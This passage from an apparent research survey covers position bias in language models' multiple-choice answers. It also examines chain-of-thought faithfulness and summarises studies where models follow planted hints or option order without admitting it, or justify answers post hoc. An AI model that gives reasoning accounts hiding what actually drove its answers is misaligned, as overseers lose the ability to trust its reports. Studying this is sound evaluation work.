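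A preference measured with identical options also poorly predicts how often real answers change. In Laya's usual layout, fine-tuning with shuffled options led to fewer changed answers than fine-tuning without shuffling, but to a stronger preference when the options were identical. After fine-tuning with shuffling, the most probable of the 12 places got 2.2 times the probability of the least probable, compared with 1.4 times after fine-tuning without it.

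### Which causes an investigator can name

After an ordinary shuffle, and a check on how often answers change without one, an investigator can say that reordering the options changed some of the model's answers. If the model also favors certain positions when every content has appeared in each of them equally often, the investigator can call this position bias, without saying whether letters or places are responsible. More specific claims need further conditions:

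| Claim | Extra condition | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Letters influence the answer | Move the letters and leave the contents in place | The model's choices follow particular letters |
| Place or surroundings influence the answer | Move each option together with its letter | The chosen content changes although every content keeps its letter |
| The model prefers certain places | Use identical options with randomly assigned letters | Some places get more of the choices |
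| The surrounding options influence the answer | Fix the candidates and rearrange the rest | The model switches from one candidate to another |
| Order matters more than other small edits | Reword the prompt and leave the options in place | Rewording changes fewer answers than reordering |

The first two conditions put letters out of order, which can lower accuracy by itself. The investigator should therefore compare several out-of-order lists with one another, as well as with the normal list. Otherwise, errors caused by the unusual lettering could be mistaken for a bias toward certain letters.

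## Do models that reason at length still depend on option order?

If a model multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 before considering the options, the letter and position of 7.2% should have little effect on its answer. Reasoning should therefore reduce position bias, and a large comparison by Li and colleagues found that it usually does. However, another 2026 study, by Xiao Wang, found more position bias on the questions where models reasoned longest.

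### Reasoning narrows the gap between letters

Li and colleagues measured the gap between a model's best and worst letters on MMLU both with and without reasoning. Most of their results come from models with no built-in thinking phase. To make these models reason, the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Here are six of the eight models, with the gaps in percentage points:

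| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The largest drop in the gap, from 56.9 points to 5.1 for the smallest model, combines the effect of reasoning with the effect of removing worked examples from the prompt. Reasoning alone cut that model's gap from 56.9 points to 5.5 with examples and from 15.3 to 5.1 without them. Averaged over all eight models, the gap fell from 14.5 points to 2.9 with examples and from 8.0 to 3.5 without them.

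GPT-5.2 is the main exception. Reasoning left its gap unchanged without examples and raised it from 2.2 to 8.1 points with them. In Chinese, its gap with reasoning was 20.8 points, compared with 6.0 in Arabic and Japanese and 4.1 in Spanish. Li and colleagues used only 1,425 questions in each of these languages, so chance could produce a gap of about two points, but not one of 20.8. They do not explain the Chinese result. Some Qwen models had even larger gaps outside English. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic.

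Li and colleagues also claim that "thinking" models, which write a long trace before answering, are almost immune to position bias. They base this on two models from one developer. Thinking mode narrowed DeepSeek-V3.2's gap. DeepSeek-V4's gap was already so small that thinking could hardly reduce it, and its accuracy fell, which Li and colleagues attribute to overthinking easy questions. They did not test GPT-5.2 in a thinking mode, so the study does not show whether longer reasoning would have closed its gap in Chinese.

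### Longer traces, more bias

In *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026), Xiao Wang scores position bias for each question and compares questions with short and long traces. Bias rose with trace length in 12 of 13 configurations. DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, had a bias score of 0.019 overall, but 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest traces.

A correlation like this can't show that the extra reasoning causes the bias, because long and short traces come from different questions. Xiao Wang therefore added a truncation experiment, which cuts a finished trace at some point and lets the model continue from there. Continuations from an early cut and a late cut of the same trace share the same question and option order. If the late ones end more often at the model's favored letter, something in the text between the two cuts made the model more likely to choose it.

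Such a result is better evidence than the correlation, but it has two weaknesses. First, only long traces can be cut late, so unless cuts are compared within the same trace, harder questions will again be overrepresented among the late cuts. Second, a late cut may come after the model has already settled on an answer. Suppose a model writes "A looks right" after 300 words and then continues for another 1,000. Continuations from later points will mostly end at A, while those from earlier points will vary more. The share of A answers then rises with the position of the cut, even though a model that stopped at 300 words would also have answered A. Truncation can locate where in a trace the bias appears, but showing that a shorter trace would have been less biased requires an experiment in which the model actually reasons less.

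### Can both findings be right?

The two studies mostly measure different things, and their numbers are quite consistent. If DeepSeek-R1's overall score of 0.019 is the average over all questions, the longest quarter contributes 0.071 ÷ 4, or about 0.018, of it. The other three quarters would then average less than 0.002, so the model would be almost unbiased on most questions and noticeably biased on a minority.

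Such a minority would barely affect Li and colleagues' gap. A gap of 6 points on a quarter of the questions and zero on the rest averages 1.5 points, the same as DeepSeek-V4's gap with reasoning. Preferences can also cancel out, as they may have in Hanna and Feng's experiment, where reasoning evened out accuracy across letters but barely changed how many answers depended on order.

The models also differ. DeepSeek-R1 is older than V3.2 and V4, and smaller related models behave very differently from it, as the law-school results below show. So "reasoning models" may be too broad a category for either conclusion.

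The simplest explanation for the correlation between trace length and position bias is that hard questions produce both long traces and near-ties between options, which a preference for one position can decide. A model that writes more when it is unsure will show more bias on its longest traces, even if the writing has no effect on the bias.

The correlation could even have the wrong sign. In this invented example, a model answers 200 questions, half of them easy, and longer reasoning makes its answers less sensitive to order on both kinds:

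| Questions | Short traces: answers that change with order | Long traces: answers that change with order |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4% of 90 | 2% of 10 |
| Hard | 40% of 10 | 30% of 90 |
| All | 7.6% | 27.2% |

An experimenter who saw only the bottom row would conclude that long reasoning more than triples the effect of order. Adjusting for accuracy helps only partly, because a model can answer two questions correctly by very different margins.

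Some evidence also suggests that trace length is partly a consequence of bias. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models form a guess as soon as they read a question, and tend to reflect excessively when their later reasoning conflicts with it. They supported this with correlations and two experiments that intervened on the models. They did not study option order, but their finding fairly directly implies that if position bias leads a model to guess A first and its calculation then points to C, the bias will probably make the trace longer.

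Studies of other biases show that correlations with reasoning length can be hard to interpret or weak. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined how models' own values shape their numerical estimates and found that in most models, longer reasoning went with less bias, not more. For Claude Opus 4.7, this was true of eight of the nine questions. But the study warns against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias, because the models wrote more and made more separate estimates when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that they regarded as bad. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that wrong answers followed longer traces on average. The correlations between length and correctness were only −0.15 to −0.23, so length accounted for about 2% to 5% of the variation in correctness.

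A cleaner design changes the amount of reasoning and keeps the questions fixed. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) did this for a set of cognitive biases. It gave reasoning models limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens of thinking and asked for ten answers under each condition, making 12,350 calls to seven models in total. It also counted the tokens the models actually used, because a model with a limit of 8,192 may stop after 500. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned more, and the reasoning model was not less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart in any of the four model families.

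Those results concern the content of the questions, so they don't carry over to option order, but the same design could be used to test it. An experimenter could ask each question with its options in every cyclic shift under each thinking limit, repeating some requests to measure random variation, and see whether answers to the same questions become more or less sensitive to order. If Xiao Wang is right that length drives the bias, answers to the hard questions should become more sensitive as the limit rises. That sensitivity should stay the same or fall if difficulty explains the correlation.

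### Shuffled law-school questions

Ku's experiments on the law-school admission test also include DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy was 97.7% in the original order and 97.4% after the shuffle. Fourteen answers went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, together 2.4% of the 1,037 questions.

Ku's five repeats of each question in the same order provide a rough resampling control. When five answers don't all agree, the smallest possible disagreement is four against one, and then 4 of the 10 possible pairs differ. Multiplying the share of questions without full agreement by 0.4 therefore gives the minimum rate at which two repeats differ:

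| Model | Right/wrong changes after the shuffle | Questions without full agreement | Two repeats differ (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.1% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.4% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 6.2% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 25.0% | 55.4% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 29.7% | 64.7% | 25.9% |

The second column is also a minimum, so small differences between the columns mean little. The strongest models give so few wrong answers that switches between wrong options could add almost nothing to their share of changed answers. GPT-5 could have changed at most 1.4% of its answers after the shuffle, fewer than it changed on the repeat run. Its first answers in the repeat experiment were less accurate than its original ones (97.3% compared with 98.8%), so the two runs may have differed in some other way. Order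 had no visible effect on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and at most a small one on DeepSeek-R1.

This is consistent with Xiao Wang's result for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 got nearly all of these questions right, so there were few close calls where position bias could change the answer. Ku did not sort the questions by trace length, and 25 changed answers would be too few to say much about the quarter with the longest traces.

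The two distilled models learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces and write in the same format, yet they changed at least ten times as many answers as it did. In one of Ku's examples, a question about playing cards used as money, the 7-billion-parameter model reasons at length about whether the cards were available and never reaches the assumption the argument needs. A long trace doesn't make a model's answer stable if the reasoning fails to distinguish between the options.

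These results also do not prove that reasoning makes the large models stable. Ku switched off thinking in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their accuracy by 3.4 and 2.5 points, but shuffled the options only with thinking on. Both models were about 95% accurate, so their answers might have stayed stable under shuffling even without written reasoning.

### A medical model that kept answering "B"

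The clearest report of reasoning making position bias worse is *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which tested Google's small medical model MedGemma-4B on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. One question was which artery in a network of blood vessels in the nose is not a branch of the external carotid. The model chose the correct option, the anterior ethmoidal artery, when it was at B. After a shuffle put that option at A and a branch of the superior labial artery at B, the model answered B again.

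The model seems to be following a letter here, but this can't be evidence about its reasoning, because the prompt told it to answer with a single letter. A model can also keep choosing the same letter without ignoring the content. Ok and colleagues report that Phi-3-mini, another small model, chose A in all four orders of a question about the energy a radiator gives off. In the three orders where the correct answer, "heat", was not at A, it still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, so two of the three wrong answers were fairly close.

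Sadanandan and Behzadan tested reasoning separately and found that asking the model to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 47.6% to 41.9% and raised its position bias score from 0.137 to 0.275. They define the score as the average difference, over the four letters, between how often the model chose a letter and how often that letter was correct. In the same paper, A was correct 32.2% of the time, and the model chose it 45.9% of the time without reasoning and 52.3% with it. Applying the formula to all four letters gives 0.069 and 0.101, which don't match the reported scores. By this calculation, reasoning increased the bias by about half instead of doubling it.

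Even the smaller increase may have come partly from the way the program read the answers. The researchers stopped every output after 256 tokens, and the program recorded the first valid letter it found. A model that reasons through the options one by one begins with "A)". In one printed example, about a white patch in a baby's mouth, the model discusses tuberculosis (A) and has just started on lichen planus (B) when it hits the limit. The program recorded A, although the model had not yet reached the correct answer, D. Traces that end too early could produce many extra As even if the model didn't prefer that letter.

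The paper's best-known figure, that shuffling changed 59.1% of answers, also needs caution. Accuracy reportedly fell to 27.3% after a random shuffle and 20.2% after a cyclic shift by one place. But another experiment combined the answers from four orders on 1,000 of the questions, and accuracy in a single order averaged 45.1%. The model can't average 45.1% across four different orders and also drop to chance whenever the options move.

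One possible explanation is that the program graded the shuffled questions with the original answer key. It would then mark an answer wrong whenever the model chose the correct option under its new letter, which would also explain a score below chance after the cyclic shift. A model that repeated its favorite letters would score around 25%. If the program also compared letters when it counted changed answers, many of the 59.1% would be cases where the model chose the same option under a new letter. In any case, the unshuffled accuracy in that experiment matches the accuracy with the direct-answer prompt, so the figure doesn't describe a model that reasons.

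### When no option is correct

Reasoning can help a model favor one option more clearly when the question has an answer to work out, but on questions about preferences, two options may stay nearly tied however long the model thinks.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk, then swapped their order and asked again. When seven models answered without reasoning, position never decided the choice in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better. It decided 14% of choices where a higher return came with higher risk, and 42% where the model valued the two portfolios about equally.

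The researchers then had four of the models explain their reasoning before choosing. They measured the bonus for the first portfolio in log-odds, the scale on which a model's scores become probabilities. Zero means no preference for either place. The last two columns convert the bonus into the chance that a model would choose the first portfolio if it valued both equally, with sampling at a temperature of 1:

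| Model | Bonus, no reasoning | Bonus, reasoning | Chooses first if tied, no reasoning | Chooses first if tied, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 59% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 58% | 24% |

Position bias grew in all four models, and in Qwen3-8B it also changed direction. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the reasoning traces may rationalize a preference for a position instead of removing it.

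Reasoning increased the influence of position relative to the options' content. It also made the models more decisive, which would enlarge every difference between the options, including the one due to position. The increase in how strongly their scores responded to return and risk ranged from 4% for Gemma to nearly five times for Llama. But dividing each position bonus by the strength of that response still leaves a bias 1.6 to 3.2 times as large as without reasoning. These are all small models prompted to reason, and a model trained to reason at length might behave differently.

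In fact, a comparison of two larger models went the other way. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, had models judge which of two written answers was better, using four datasets in which people had already marked a preference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 come from the same family, but only R1 is a reasoning model. The table gives their agreement with the human choice when the preferred answer was in first or second place:

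| Dataset | V3, first | V3, second | R1, first | R1, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 39% | 93% | 60% | 85% |
| Orca-DPO | 59% | 91% | 71% | 82% |
| Py-DPO | 61% | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Truthy-DPO | 59% | 79% | 73% | 78% |

The paper emphasizes that reasoning models prefer the later answer, and R1 does so in all four datasets. V3's preference is much stronger, however, with an average gap between the two positions of 34.5 points, compared with 11 for R1. Reasoning may have helped in judging written answers because they give a judge plenty to check, such as errors in code, and hurt in choosing between portfolios of equal value because there was nothing more to find. But the studies also used very different models.

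### The newest models

Only a few shuffle results cover models from the summer of 2026 or later, and they give little evidence about reasoning. Ok and colleagues tested three OpenAI models with a resampling control, and only GPT-6 Luna showed a clear effect of order. They ended each question with "Answer:" and didn't ask the models to show any working.

In the options-only test from *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, GPT-5.6 chose each of the four answer positions almost equally often and scored about 50% wherever the correct answer appeared. But the test hid the questions, so the models had no problem to reason through.

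No published experiment seems to have shuffled the options for any of these newer models while varying how long they reason. Their low overall rates of changed answers are consistent with Li and colleagues' conclusion, but they would also be consistent with a bias like the one Xiao Wang reports if it affected only the hardest questions.

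## Does the written reasoning admit that position decided the answer?

Shuffling can show that position influenced an answer, but someone who reads a single reasoning trace sees only one order. If the trace doesn't mention position, the reader will assume that its arguments explain the answer. An experimenter can check that assumption by comparing traces from both orders.

### Reading two traces side by side

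Suppose a model favors A. On the Huhulian question, A is 24% in the original order and 7.2% after a cyclic shift by two places. The model might write these two invented traces:

| Option at A | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | "24% of Huhulians own at least four TVs." | A (24%) |
| 7.2% | "24% of the 30% who own a TV have at least four, and 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072." | A (7.2%) |

The experimenter first checks whether each trace argues for the option in the favored position, as both do here, and then whether the cited facts change between traces. In this pair, the 24% is a share of all Huhulians in one trace and of TV owners in the other. Finally, the experimenter looks for any mention of order, such as "I can't separate these two, so I'll take the first", which would be an admission that position decided the answer. A statement like "A fits best" wouldn't count because it only names the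 answer.

Because traces also vary when the order stays the same, the experimenter needs several from each order. If the model misreads the 24% in 70% of traces when that option is at A, and in 30% when it is at C, order is affecting how the model interprets the question. (The fixed-trace test can't help because it uses the same trace for both orders.)

Traces like these can be unfaithful even if neither contains an obvious lie. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) call an explanation faithful if a reader can use it to predict what the model will do on other inputs. A reader of the second trace above would predict that the model will choose 7.2% wherever it appears. If the model switches to 24% when 24% moves to A, that prediction is wrong.

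Checking a single trace for coherence often won't reveal the problem. In one of Chua and colleagues' examples, a misleading prompt led GPT-3.5 to argue that a falling stock of capital goods would help growth more than investment tax credits, because businesses might be investing in more efficient technology. The researchers read traces from MMLU questions where the prompt pushed the model toward a wrong answer. In 27.2% of GPT-3.5's traces, the model gave that answer and supported it with an internally consistent argument.

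### Swapping the items in a comparison

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) compared traces from yes/no questions instead of lists of options. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", and collected ten responses to each question. Unlike shuffling options, swapping X and Y reverses the correct answer, so a model that answers No to both questions has contradicted itself.

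Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered No. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered No. Across 200 responses to each question, it answered No to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

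The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned toward Yes or No by at least 5 points across all questions of that type.
- The question it did worse on was the one where that lean pointed to the wrong answer.

The rates ranged from 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%. Earlier versions of the study, which included more ambiguous questions, reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%.

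In the median model, 52% of unfaithful pairs showed only changed facts, such as two release dates for the same film, and another 18% showed a changed argument with the same facts. Changed facts are harder to interpret because a question's wording might affect which facts the model recalls, and the model might then derive its answer from those facts. Changed arguments are better evidence of post-hoc reasoning because different recall can't explain them. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity partly encoded the lean before the reasoning began, but they say they haven't definitively established whether the answer or the argument came first.

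The models in these experiments lean toward the word "Yes" or "No", not toward whichever item comes first, so the rates don't measure position bias. But the same comparison of facts and arguments works for traces from shuffled options.

### Planting a position cue

Much of this research goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models worked examples before the test question and reordered the options in those examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)". They did not shuffle the options in the test question. According to Chua and colleagues, the models then wrote reasoning that justified "(A)" on the test question.

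The largest drop in accuracy that Turpin and colleagues reported across their experiments was 36%. Some of those experiments used prompts where a user suggested an answer, so the figure can't be attributed to the "(A)" pattern alone.

A planted cue has a practical advantage over a plain shuffle because the experimenter knows in advance which mistake to expect. After a run of examples answered "(A)", for instance, the experimenter can predict that the model will choose A more often on questions where A is wrong. A plain shuffle can change answers in any direction, so the experimenter has to work out from the results which position the model favors.

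Chua and colleagues turn this kind of prediction into a score by taking how often a model chooses a particular wrong option with the cue and subtracting how often it does so without the cue. If a model picks the wrong option at A on 10% of questions normally and 25% after the planted examples, the score is 15 points. Random changes mostly cancel out because they affect both figures.

The disadvantage of a planted cue is that it tests how easily a pattern in the prompt can influence the model's answer, which may have little to do with the model's own preference for a letter or position. A model could ignore the pattern in the examples and still favor D, or show no preference until it sees the examples.

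Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tried a similar cue on three closed models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. They used 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and put three worked examples before each one. In the control condition, the correct answers in the examples stayed in their original places. In the other two conditions, they were always at B, and the correct answer to the test question was also at B in one condition and somewhere else in the other.

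| Model | Accuracy change, correct answer at B | Accuracy change, correct answer elsewhere | Chose B when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 points | +4 points | 2% |
| ChatGPT | −1 point | +1 point | 2% |
| Gemini | −7 points | +10 points | 1% |

Gemini's first column fell and its second rose, the opposite of what a pull toward B would cause. The last column is also no higher than expected without a cue. In a separate experiment on the same questions, these models got 8% to 14% wrong. If those mistakes were spread evenly over four wrong options, about 2% to 3.5% of all answers would be wrong answers at B.

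None of the models' explanations mentioned position. This is almost no evidence about whether the explanations were honest, because position had hardly any influence on the answers. Even if the cue had caused every wrong B, it would account for only about five answers across the three models. If explanations mentioned such influence 40% of the time, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the five did.

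The same models were much easier to influence with an explicit hint, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, they chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. So the lack of any mention of position in the first experiment isn't evidence that these models generally explain what influenced them.

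### How often do models acknowledge a cue?

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged hints that influenced their answers. He asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. He counted a model as influenced if it switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning trace both mentioned the hint and relied on it.

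For hints written out in the prompt, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across types of hint, models acknowledged their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5% of influenced cases, an expert's opinion in 53.9%, and an answer key obtained through unauthorized access in 79.4%. Because the rate varies so much by type of hint, an average over all of them is a poor guide to how often models would acknowledge position.

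Young included one position cue, which moved the hinted answer to A in the test question itself. Unlike in Turpin and colleagues' design, each prompt contained only one question, so the model was never shown a run of correct answers at A. It was shown only a list of options in some order. Only 186 of 5,976 runs (3.1%) were counted as influenced by the cue, and without repeats in the same order, it's unclear how many of those answers would have changed anyway. Young left these cases out of the comparison of acknowledgement rates.

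The direct evidence on whether models admit to an effect of position is therefore thin:

| Study | What the researchers did | Effect on answers | Traces mentioning position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | Swapped two answers that GPT-3.5 had to compare | Choice changed 51% of the time | None in a hand-checked sample |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Put the correct answer at B in three worked examples | No visible pull toward B | None |
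| Young | Moved a wrong option to A in the test question | 3.1% switched to that option | Not compared |

The first row is the most informative because the order of the answers clearly mattered. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that followed one of nine biases and found that the responses mentioned only two of them, a user's suggested answer and an argument placed in the prompt. But they assumed that GPT-3.5 would never change its choice without a swap, so 51% probably overstates the effect of position.

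The measured rates also depend on the method used to judge the traces. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, it found acknowledgement in 69.7% of influenced cases. Young's alternative method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, found it in 82.6% of the same cases. For traces from Qwen3.5-27B, the rates were 68.3% and 98.9%. A keyword search can count a trace as acknowledging a hint even when the trace mentions the hint only to dismiss it.

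In July 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported a similar problem when it reassessed hint-based tests. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) had found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of the hints that influenced it, while Young's figure was 74.8%. When Redwood used Claude 3 Opus as the judge, its result for DeepSeek-R1 was close to the 2025 study's. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same transcripts, it found that the model acknowledged hints much more often, and Redwood had no answer key to show which judge was right.

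Redwood mainly wanted to know whether these tests still work. Anthropic had reported that its recent models rarely followed hints any more, which would leave little to measure. Redwood tested ten Claude models and 20 others, and all of them sometimes followed wrong hints. None of the six hints involved position. The closest was a black square placed beside the correct option in ten worked examples and beside the hinted option in the test question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed this pattern on 24% of the eligible questions where the square marked a wrong answer. Unexplained patterns in worked examples can therefore still influence a fairly recent model, even though Afolabi and colleagues' weaker position cue had no visible effect.

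All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the reason is that a model given a correct hint may work out the answer itself on the second attempt. To check this, Redwood ran each missed question without the hint five times in total and dropped any that the model ever got right. This removed about 41% of the questions and cut the median gap to 19 points. The same problem would affect a study of position. If the favored position holds the correct answer, the reasoning may leave position out because the model didn't need it. The omission is easier to interpret when the favored position holds a wrong option.

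An automated research system ran these experiments, and the author estimates about an 85% chance that all the basic conclusions are accurate. For the newest models, the judge could read only a summary of the reasoning. The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely acknowledged them, but the summaries may have left out some acknowledgements.

Whether a judge finds an admission can depend heavily on which text it reads. Young searched for hint-related keywords in the models' thinking and in their final answers. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking text and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young takes this as evidence that models recognize a hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the thinking. In either case, a judge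 that reads only the explanation given to the user could miss an admission in the thinking.

### Does silence mean concealment?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can omit a hint and still be faithful in what it does include. They regard a trace as a compressed account of a complicated computation, and argue that tests requiring a mention of the hint wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful.

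Researchers sampled many traces per question and measured the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 traces for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. If every trace had the same independent chance of mentioning the hint, a 13.4% chance per trace would be enough to produce that result, since 1 − (1 − 0.134)¹⁶ is about 0.9. At that rate, someone who read one trace would usually see no mention.

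When the hint was a pattern of black squares, drawing more samples barely increased how often the smaller models mentioned it. If compression were the only reason those traces left out the squares, at least some of them would probably mention the squares. Position patterns in worked examples are probably more like the squares than like a hint that gives a professor's opinion, because nothing in the prompt draws attention to the position patterns.

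Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a hint could work through a trace that never mentioned it. They generated one trace with the hint and one without, then combined prompts and traces. If p(prompt, trace) is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are:

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, plain trace) − p(plain prompt, plain trace)

indirect effect = p(plain prompt, hinted trace) − p(plain prompt, plain trace)

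Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 20% with the plain prompt and plain trace. If adding only the hint raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 10 points. If replacing only the trace raises it to 45%, the indirect effect is 25 points. For the black squares, the indirect effect was generally larger, so much of their influence came through traces that did not mention them.

This method would suit Turpin and colleagues' position cue well. The cue is in the worked examples, so the test question's options stay in the same order and the letters in the trace still refer to the right ones. An ordinary shuffle reorders those options, so the letters might refer to the wrong ones.

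An indirect effect could arise just because the model copies the trace's last line, so it doesn't show that the reasoning before that line affected the answer. Removing the stated conclusion first, as in the fixed-trace test, would help to rule out copying.

Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment leaves a similar uncertainty. They suggest rationalization as one possible explanation, but also that reasoning may have introduced what they call path dependence. For example, a model might start by describing the first portfolio's strengths, and that opening might steer the rest of the trace. The argument would then have helped produce the choice, even though the model never mentioned order.

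Another possible defense of a trace that doesn't mention an influence is that the model has no access to it. This defense is weak for written hints, since models often mention them while thinking. It is stronger for a pattern in worked examples, because a model could notice that every answer was "(A)" without knowing that this had affected its own answer. It is strongest for a preference acquired in training, because the prompt contains only one order and no sign of the preference, so the model has no direct way to tell that it would have answered differently in another order.

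Chua and colleagues found that training a model to resist a written cue did little to reduce its position bias. They trained GPT-3.5 to reason the same way whether or not a user had suggested an answer, which cut the effect of suggestions from 23% to 3%. But the model still changed 49% of its choices when the options were swapped, compared with 51% before training. The researchers suggest that this was because there was no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. They also couldn't train directly against position bias in the same way, because a list of options always has some order.

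So it may be unreasonable to expect a model to write "I chose this because it came first", but it is more reasonable to expect it to write that two options seem about equally good when it is undecided. If its traces describe 24% as clearly correct in one order and 7.2% as clearly correct in the other, they are misleading about the model's certainty, even if the model could not have known about its position bias.

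An experimenter could separately test whether the model has access to information about the position effect. After a set of worked examples, the experimenter could ask the model which letters the correct answers had. If it can't identify them, a plausible explanation is that it left the pattern out of its reasoning because it hadn't detected it. For a position preference acquired in training, the experimenter could ask the model how likely it is to keep its answer if the options move, then compare its predictions with what it does. Accurate predictions would suggest that the model had usable information about its own instability and left it out of the trace. They wouldn't prove concealment, because the model might have used that information only when asked.

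## Does a stable answer show that the reasoning produced it?

Suppose a model chooses 7.2% in all 24 orders of the Huhulian question and writes out 0.24 × 0.3 every time. This shows that its answer depends on the question and the contents of the four options, but not on their order. It doesn't show that the written multiplication produced the answer, because any method that ignores order would also pass the test, including one that makes no use of the written reasoning.

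### Three ways to pass without the reasoning

Recall is the simplest other explanation for a stable answer. The Huhulian question comes from a public set of algebra problems, so a model may have seen it in training. It could remember 7.2% and write the multiplication only because the prompt asks for steps. Shuffling detects a model that remembers only the letter, but a model that remembers the content passes both the re-solve test and the fixed-trace test.

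A model can also use a cue that stays with an option when the order changes. In the four-option version of the question, "pick the second-smallest number" gives 7.2% in every order. With verbal options, the classic cue is length. Exam writers often add qualifications to make the correct option strictly true, which makes it the longest. Wording can also be a cue, for example if the wrong options tend to contain "always" or "never".

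The third way is to eliminate options. Only about a quarter of the 30% who own a TV have four, so the answer must be well under 15%, which rules out 24% and 15.6%. The model might then prefer 7.2% because 4.67% looks oddly precise. This is partly real reasoning, and a trace that described it would be faithful. If the trace shows the full multiplication instead, it describes a calculation the model didn't need.

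All three methods produce a same-content rate of 100%. More shuffles won't distinguish them from a real solution, because none of them uses the order of the options.

### What the options give away

An options-only (or choices-only) test, like the one on legal questions described earlier, shows how much the options reveal. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran one in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, with 12 models and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, the school science questions, where guessing usually gets about 25%. Reasoning significantly raised the options-only score in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised it only slightly.

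In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro received four options without the question: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, so the engine was correct. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong. Shuffling the original options would not have revealed that the model was choosing the odd one out, since the engine is the non-kitchen item in any position.

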